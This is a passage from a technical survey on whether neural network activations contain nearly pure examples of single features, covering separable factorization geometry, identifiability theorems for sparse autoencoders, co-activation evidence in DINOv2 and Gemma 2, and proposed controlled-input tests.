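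Dividing by the first coordinate would work here. More generally, one can divide each column $x$ by $p^\top x$ (with $p$ now a vector) if $p^\top w_k$ is positive for every feature. The denominator of XRAY's score also requires such a vector. But such a vector exists only if all feature directions lie strictly on the same side of some hyperplane through the origin.

With many features, this is unlikely for random directions. Wendel's theorem gives the probability that $r$ directions in $m$ dimensions all lie on one side of some hyperplane, provided that each direction is as likely as its opposite and that any $m$ of them are linearly independent:

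$$2^{-(r-1)} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \binom{r-1}{i}.$$

This is also the probability of at most $m-1$ heads in $r-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It is exactly one half when $r = 2m$ and falls quickly as $r$ increases further. For activations with 768 values, it is 50 percent with 1,536 features, about 5 percent with 1,600 and about 0.003 percent with 1,700.

If no such hyperplane exists, the nonnegative combinations of the directions fill the whole space, so the cone has no extreme rays. With somewhat more than $2m$ features, the combinations usually still fill the space after removing any one direction, so every feature direction is a nonnegative combination of the others. The linear-program test from the first section would then discard every pure column.

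The unrestricted weights cause this problem. If the weights summed to one, features of length one would all be corners of the convex hull, however many there were, and SNPA could in principle find them.

Trained networks need not have random directions, but one common alternative is no better for the cone. Cui and colleagues follow earlier work on toy models in assuming that the inner product of any two feature directions is zero or negative. If there are more than $m$ such directions, they are linearly dependent. Moving the negative terms of the dependence to the other side gives a vector

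$$u = \sum_i a_i w_i = \sum_j c_j w_j, \qquad a_i, c_j \ge 0,$$

where the two sums have no feature in common. Its squared length is $\sum_{i,j} a_i c_j\, w_i^\top w_j$, which cannot be positive, so $u$ is zero. Some nonnegative combination of features therefore cancels completely, and no vector $p$ can have a positive inner product with all of them.

Activations taken directly after a ReLU do not have the sign problem. All their values are nonnegative, so their sums are positive and their cone has extreme rays.

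But the constant $b$ can still make the pure examples hard to identify. It acts like a component present in every column, so $b + h_k w_k$ does not lie along $w_k$. To subtract $b$, one would have to know it or find an input on which no feature is active. Subtracting the average activation instead moves the origin into the interior of the data's hull, as with the archetypal SAEs. The cone then becomes a whole subspace, which has no extreme rays.

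An SAE's learned constant may not equal $b$ either. In Dorrell's idealised problem, with a large enough dictionary and almost no sparsity penalty, the best constant is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations. The median is certain to equal $b$ if at least half of all inputs have no active feature. For independent features, that means an average of at most about 0.7 active features per input.

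### What theorems on sparse autoencoders assume

Theorems on SAEs rely on the sparsity of the weights, so they do not require the features to be edges of a cone. Shi and colleagues caution that such a theorem applies to a real network only if its assumptions hold there, or if a further result covers the case where they are violated. Finding a feature with a recognisable label is not enough to show that the theorem applies.

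Cui and colleagues prove recovery in the limit where each feature's probability of being active goes to zero, again assuming that inner products are zero or negative. In that limit, inputs with two active features become negligible compared with those that have one. This sparsity assumption is much stronger than separability, which needs only one pure example per feature. If 0.1 features are active on average, 95 percent of the inputs with any active feature are pure, but with an average of 5, only 3.4 percent are. Cui and colleagues state the theorem as exact recovery for arbitrary inputs, but that can be right only for inputs with a single active feature, because the directions in both failed examples above satisfy the theorem's condition.

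Dorrell assumes separability itself, crediting Donoho and Stodden, and adds an input on which nothing is active. He studies dictionaries that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the weights, without the restrictions of any particular encoder. Let $\bar h_j$ be the average weight of feature $j$ over all inputs, $h_j^*$ its weight in its pure example, and $\theta_{kj}$ the angle between atoms $k$ and $j$. A dictionary with one atom per feature passes Dorrell's test if, for every $k$,

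$$\sum_{j \ne k} (1 - \cos\theta_{kj})\,\frac{\bar h_j}{h_j^*} \;\le\; 1.$$

The test is whether mixing a little of the other features into the weights of atom $k$ could lower the loss. On inputs where feature $k$ is inactive, its weight is already zero, so the change may make it negative. Raising the weights to keep them nonnegative increases the penalty. Feature $k$ is inactive on the pure examples of the other features and on the empty input, so these inputs help prevent small changes to the correct dictionary from lowering the loss.

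If the atoms are orthogonal and the pure examples have typical strength, each term is the frequency of a feature. The condition then allows at most one other active feature on average. With five active, the pure examples would have to be about five times as strong as usual. If the condition must cover every arrangement of the atoms, including opposite atoms, the limit falls to one half.

Mixed inputs can also stabilise a dictionary, so a dictionary may pass the test even when this inequality fails. Passing is necessary for an optimum but not sufficient, so separability does not guarantee recovery here, although it does for the algorithms in the earlier sections.

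*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces pure examples with the assumption that, for every atom $i$, the data contain two sets of active atoms that have only $i$ in common. Suppose some activations combine $(1,0,0,0)$ with $(0,1,0,0)$, and others combine $(1,0,0,0)$ with $(0,0,1,0)$. Each group fills part of a plane, and the two planes meet only along $(1,0,0,0)$, so that direction is identifiable even though no activation lies on it.

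The proof compares two SAEs trained on the same data, each using $k$ active atoms per input. If both reconstruct the activations accurately enough, the $k$-dimensional subspaces spanned by their active atoms must nearly coincide. The lines where these subspaces intersect must then nearly coincide too, which matches the atoms of the two dictionaries one to one, up to sign. The atoms in any two observed sets of active atoms must also be far from linearly dependent when taken together, because otherwise the subspaces could intersect in more than the line spanned by the shared atom.

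Two inputs that both contain feature $i$ are far more likely to share only that feature than a single input is to contain only that feature. With 10,000 independent features and an average of 50 active per input, the two inputs have about a 78 percent chance of sharing no other feature.

However, determining the subspace of one set of atoms takes at least $k$ inputs in which exactly those atoms are active. There are about $10^{135}$ ways to choose 50 features from 10,000, so if features are independent, practically no set would occur twice in any real dataset. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and with finite data the argument works only if features are correlated strongly enough for the same sets to recur.

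The inputs that share a set must also vary enough to span its subspace. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about this variation was too weak. They now require the weights for each set to spread over a region with positive volume.

Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the two SAEs nearly agree with each other. Nelson and colleagues do not claim that either one recovers the features that generated the data.

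## Do neural activations contain nearly pure examples?

Nobody has a list of the features a trained network uses, so researchers estimate how many are active on an input. Most estimates come from sparse autoencoders, whose learned units, called latents, may or may not match the network's features. No recent preprint appears to test directly whether activations are separable, though blogs and forums may contain such a test.

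### How many latents are active at once

Fel and Wang trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2-B, whose activations have 768 values. Each image produces 261 activations, most of them for small patches of the image. The SAE used an average of eight latents per activation and explained over 88 percent of the variance.

If latents were independent, an active latent would be the only one active about once in 3,000 cases, by the previous section's formula. The 1.4 million training images yield about 365 million activations, so each latent would have about 31 pure examples. Both estimates assume eight active latents per activation, a number Fel and Wang chose rather than measured.

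An activation with only one active latent is pure in the SAE's code, but it may not lie close to that latent's direction in activation space. If the SAE leaves 12 percent of the variance unexplained and its error is at right angles to the reconstruction, a typical activation (measured from the mean) lies about 20 degrees from its reconstruction.

A more direct measure would be the share of an activation's squared length that its strongest feature accounts for. A share of one half corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees between the activation and the feature, and an angle below 20 degrees requires a share above 88 percent. With eight equally strong, orthogonal features, the share is 12.5 percent and the angle is 69 degrees. There seems to be no published figure for this share in a large model. However, Fel and Wang report that rare latents tend to be stronger when active than common ones. This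 favours near-purity, because the latents most likely to be active alongside a rare one are common, and so tend to be weaker.

### Latents that are almost always present

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies dense latents, meaning those active on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in the small language model Gemma 2 2B. In the model's last layer, 21 dense latents promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. These are 20 percent of the layer's dense latents, so about 105 of the 16,384 latents in the dictionary are dense.

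Together, 105 dense latents contribute at least 10.5 active latents per token on average. If they were independent and each fired on exactly 10 percent of tokens, none would fire on only one token in 64,000. But Sun and colleagues note that dense latents fire together very often, so there may be many more such tokens. In the extreme case, all 105 would fire on the same tenth of the tokens, and none would fire on the rest.

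That extreme is unlikely because many dense latents come in pairs with opposite directions, and the two latents in a pair normally can't be active together. Most latents that fire on more than 30 percent of tokens have such a partner. If both latents in a pair fire that often, more than 60 percent of tokens activate one of the two. However, the last layer is an unfavourable case, since the middle layers have fewer dense latents.

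Sun and colleagues also checked whether dense latents are an artefact of training. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the last layer's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder, which produced almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the activations themselves contain something dense.

Some of these latents track position in a sentence or paragraph, some distinguish nouns and verbs from function words, and others track the topic over long stretches of text. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of them and suspect some combine several sparse features.

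Position is also widespread in DINOv2. Fel and Wang found three latents that are active throughout the dataset and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom. They reduce purity less than this suggests, because no one position applies to every patch and all three latents have low weights.

### Features with fixed companions

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* gives a formula that one could use to look for features that, like "labrador", are never active alone. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the 2026 paper defines the co-activation rate as

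$$q_{f,j} = \frac{\text{number of inputs on which } f \text{ and } j \text{ are both active}}{\text{number of inputs on which } f \text{ is active}}.$$

Every input that activates "labrador" should also activate "dog", so the rate would be 1 in that direction and lower in the other. Low rates for all pairs would not prove that pure examples exist. If 10,000 independent features are each active on 0.5 percent of inputs, every rate is 0.5 percent, but an input has 50 active features on average and practically no input has exactly one.

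Published results show the overall pattern of co-activation, but apparently not how many features always fire with the same other feature. In DINOv2, Fel and Wang found no clear division of latents into groups that fire together. Latents that often fire together had only slightly more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.28.

Some companions are in another part of the image. Fel and Wang describe "Elsewhere" latents, which fire on the background when an object such as a rabbit is present, but not on the object. They stop firing when the rabbit is masked. The activation for a patch that shows only grass can therefore contain information about a rabbit elsewhere in the image.

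### Why an SAE cannot settle the question

How pure an activation looks depends partly on the sparsity setting, which in a TopK SAE is simply the choice of $k$.

The type of SAE matters too. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, trained several types on the same Gemma 2 2B activations from Wikipedia text. Their "stability" score is the fraction of the distribution for which the overlap between latents stays below $1/(2K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of active latents. This limit is about 0.01 for 50 active latents and 0.11 for five. The stability score for archetypal SAEs is different because it compares training runs. The results are averages over six layers, and the last column converts the unexplained variance into an angle, as above.

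| SAE | Variance explained | "Stability" | Angle between activation and reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 88.7% | 39.3 | 20° |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6 | 30° |
| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4 | 13° |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8 | 10° |

The latents look hard to tell apart in the first row, but nearly all look distinct in the last. The type in the last row also allows negative weights, so one latent can represent two opposite features, which changes what counts as a component.

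Even whether a latent is active can depend on unrelated inputs. Fel and Wang used a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest latent activations across a whole batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this problem by setting a fixed threshold for each latent, based on 5 million tokens, before measuring co-occurrence. Co-occurrence still fell when the SAE's training objective changed, although the network stayed the same.

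An SAE can also split one feature into many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle. Suppose the latents are evenly spaced and one points at 0 degrees. The point at 45 degrees is then an equal mixture of two latents in the SAE with 4, but it has its own latent in the other two SAEs and looks pure. A method for separable NMF would not settle whether the point is pure or a mixture, because every point on a circle is a corner of the convex hull.

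A latent can detect a concept perfectly even when no example of the concept is pure. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one ReLU latent can separate a finite set of examples from the other data exactly when the two convex hulls do not intersect. Let the rabbits be $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$, and the other inputs $(0,2)$ and $(0,3)$. A latent that fires when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 picks out the rabbits without error, but the second feature is stronger than the first in both rabbits, so neither is a pure example. Purity depends on the complete pattern of active features, which the paper distinguishes from the set of inputs that activate one latent.

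Good scores on standard SAE evaluations do not remove the circularity. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

### Data and networks with known features

Synthetic data avoid the circularity because the experimenter knows the true features. Chen and colleagues varied how often features occurred together in such data and compared the learned directions with the true ones. Their similarity had a clear peak, indicating successful recovery, only when co-occurrence stayed below $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of features (0.01 for 10,000 features). An SAE is therefore least reliable for features that often occur together, which is where it is most needed to detect impurity.

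Known directions do not make purity easy to read either. If a network stores $r$ features in $m$ dimensions, with $r > m$, a linear readout of one feature also picks up others. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound on the average squared size of this cross-talk, for readouts scaled so that each feature reads itself as 1:

$$\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}.$$

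For 32,000 features in 768 dimensions, the squared cross-talk averages only 0.0013 per pair. But a pure example produces cross-talk in 31,999 other readouts, and the squares add up to about 41 on average, compared with 1 for the correct feature. The correct feature accounts for only about 2.4 percent of the total, so even a pure example looks like a mixture. Suppressing the cross-talk requires a nonlinear decoder that uses sparsity.

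Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks with known features. A linear rule is guaranteed to detect each active feature only up to a certain number of active features. With an ordinary squared-error loss, that number fell to 1, which leaves essentially no guarantee for mixed inputs. With a loss based on fourth powers, it rose from 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks grew wider. These are worst-case limits, and linear rules may often work on typical mixtures, but the results show that the training loss can determine whether mixed inputs are readable at all.

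### Factorizing activations without an SAE

Ordinary NMF rarely suits activations because they contain negative values. Splitting each value into its positive and negative parts removes the negative values but does not preserve mixtures. For example, the features $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to $(2,0)$, which becomes $(2,0,0,0)$ after splitting. The split features are $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0,0)$, which add up to $(2,1,0,1)$ instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that mentions separability, warns that such preprocessing may distort the geometry. It reports that empirical work has largely used semi-NMF, which allows negative entries in $W$ but keeps the weights nonnegative.

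In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to activations inside the MLP layers, which process each token separately, of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They used 100 to 400 components and kept only the largest entries of each one. To test a component, they had a language model describe it, then wrote sentences with and without that concept. More than three quarters of the components matched the sentences containing the concept better than those without it.

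This is evidence for interpretable components but not for separability, because semi-NMF does not require any component to be a data column. The factorization gives each token a weight on every component, so one could calculate how dominant the strongest component is for each token. Shafran and colleagues used the weights to find the tokens that activate each component most, but those tokens need not be pure.

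In their analysis of weekdays, the components for different days share a core group of neurons, and each also has its own neurons. As with "labrador" and "dog", a Monday token can be pure only if the shared core does not count as a separate component.

Fel and Wang came closer to testing the hull when they applied archetypal analysis to the activations within single images. Ten archetypes per image matched the SAE's reconstruction, even though archetypes must lie within the convex hull of the data. This supports a convex structure within images, but it doesn't show that the corners are single activations or that each corner represents a single feature. If replacing each image's ten archetypes with ten activations selected by SNPA hardly raised the error, single activations would be good corners.

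### Where nearly pure examples are most likely

Nearly pure examples may be easier to find in early layers. Shafran and colleagues found comparatively high detection scores in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2. They suggest that activations there combine fewer concepts because they have passed through fewer attention layers. But Sun and colleagues found that latents for position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent in the first ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. Even if an early activation represents one word with little of its context, it may also contain that word's position and part of speech.

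Some tokens are also specialised. DINOv2 has four "register" tokens per image that do not correspond to any patch, and Fel and Wang found hundreds of latents that fire only on them. These latents represent properties of the whole image, such as lighting and motion blur. Registers may avoid the clutter of individual patches, but they can still mix global properties, since a blurred image also has lighting.

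The cone of ReLU outputs has edges, as the previous section explained. This makes the edges easier to find but does not make the inputs purer. Many current models use other activation functions in their MLP layers that also produce negative values.

Most features in ordinary text probably have no exactly pure examples, because position, syntax and topic are nearly always present too. It is more plausible that some activations are nearly pure once this shared context is removed.

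### A test with controlled inputs

Counting the corners of the activations' convex hull would not show whether they contain nearly pure examples, because pure noise also produces many corners in high dimensions. For Gaussian noise vectors of 768 values, a vector's inner product with itself is about 28 times the typical size of its inner product with another. Even among hundreds of millions of such vectors, each one therefore lies farthest in its own direction, which makes it a corner. If the network rescales all activations to the same length, they lie on a sphere, where every point is a corner even without noise.

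A more informative test would use images whose contents the experimenter controls. Take 20 objects, and show each one alone and in all 190 pairs, always against the same background:

1. For each of the 210 combinations, average the activations over 100 images in which the objects vary in position and size.
2. Subtract the average activation for the background alone.
3. For each of the 210 averages, find the closest nonnegative combination of the others and record the angle between the two.
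4. Remove the 20 single-object averages and repeat step 3.

The averaging in step 1 reduces independent noise by a factor of 10. If the objects have orthogonal directions and their contributions simply add up with equal weights, step 3 gives these angles:

| | All 210 averages | Without single objects |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 12.9° | removed |
| Pair | 0° | 18.4° |

The single objects should thus have the 20 largest angles in the first round, whereas a random ranking would put about two of them in the top 20. If the pairs' angles stay large with the single objects present, the network does not represent a pair as the sum of its objects. A single object's angle is only 12.9 degrees because a blend of all the pairs that contain it nearly matches it, so any remaining noise must be well below that level.

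The activation must come from a token that combines information from the whole image, such as the class token. An average over patches would mix the two objects even if the network processed them separately. A copy of the network with random weights should be tested the same way to show how much of the result is due to the architecture. Borobia and colleagues used such a control for their cross-talk measurements. In ten paired layers, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised model came within 0.7 percent of the lower bound. All 40 released matrices they examined, 24 of them from SAEs, exceeded the bound by 0.6 to 20 percent.

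Passing the test would show only that the images of single objects are pure with respect to these 20 objects. The activation for a rabbit might still be divisible into, for instance, "brown" and "fluffy", and ordinary images might not contain equally pure examples.

### Removing the context from ordinary data

The next step would be to look for activations in ordinary data that point in the same directions as the single objects. This requires removing context without a matching background image. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) subtracts the average activation so that the SAE learns variation around it instead of a shared offset. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also stores each activation's coefficient on the first principal component separately, and compares this with setting aside a random direction. Both steps can help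 an SAE, but subtracting the average leaves the cone of the activations with no edges.

Projecting out separately measured context directions avoids this problem. Let $P$ project onto the orthogonal complement of directions measured on blank images or neutral text. If the shared vector $b$ lies in their span, then $Pb = 0$ and

$$Px = \sum_k h_k\,P w_k.$$

The projection does not change the weights, and one does not need to know how strong the context was. A pure example now lies exactly along $Pw_k$. One could count how many ordinary activations lie within 20 degrees of each object's projected direction, and compare the counts with those for random directions that have the same variance in the data. However, features that differ only in the removed directions become indistinguishable.

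For text, one can compare two inputs that differ as little as possible. The difference between their activations is

$$x - x' = \sum_k (h_k - h'_k)\,w_k,$$

so the constant and every feature with equal weight in both inputs cancel. Adding a word is better than swapping one, because a swap subtracts the old word's features from those of the new one.

Small changes to a text can still affect many features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared pairs of clean and altered inputs using SAEs for all 26 layers of a Gemma model, with 425,984 latents in total. Between 10,700 and 31,100 latents differed per example, or about 410 to 1,200 per layer. Averaging the difference over many contexts would remove changes specific to one sentence. But if adding the word "labrador" always activates the "dog" feature along with the "labrador" feature, the average will still contain both.
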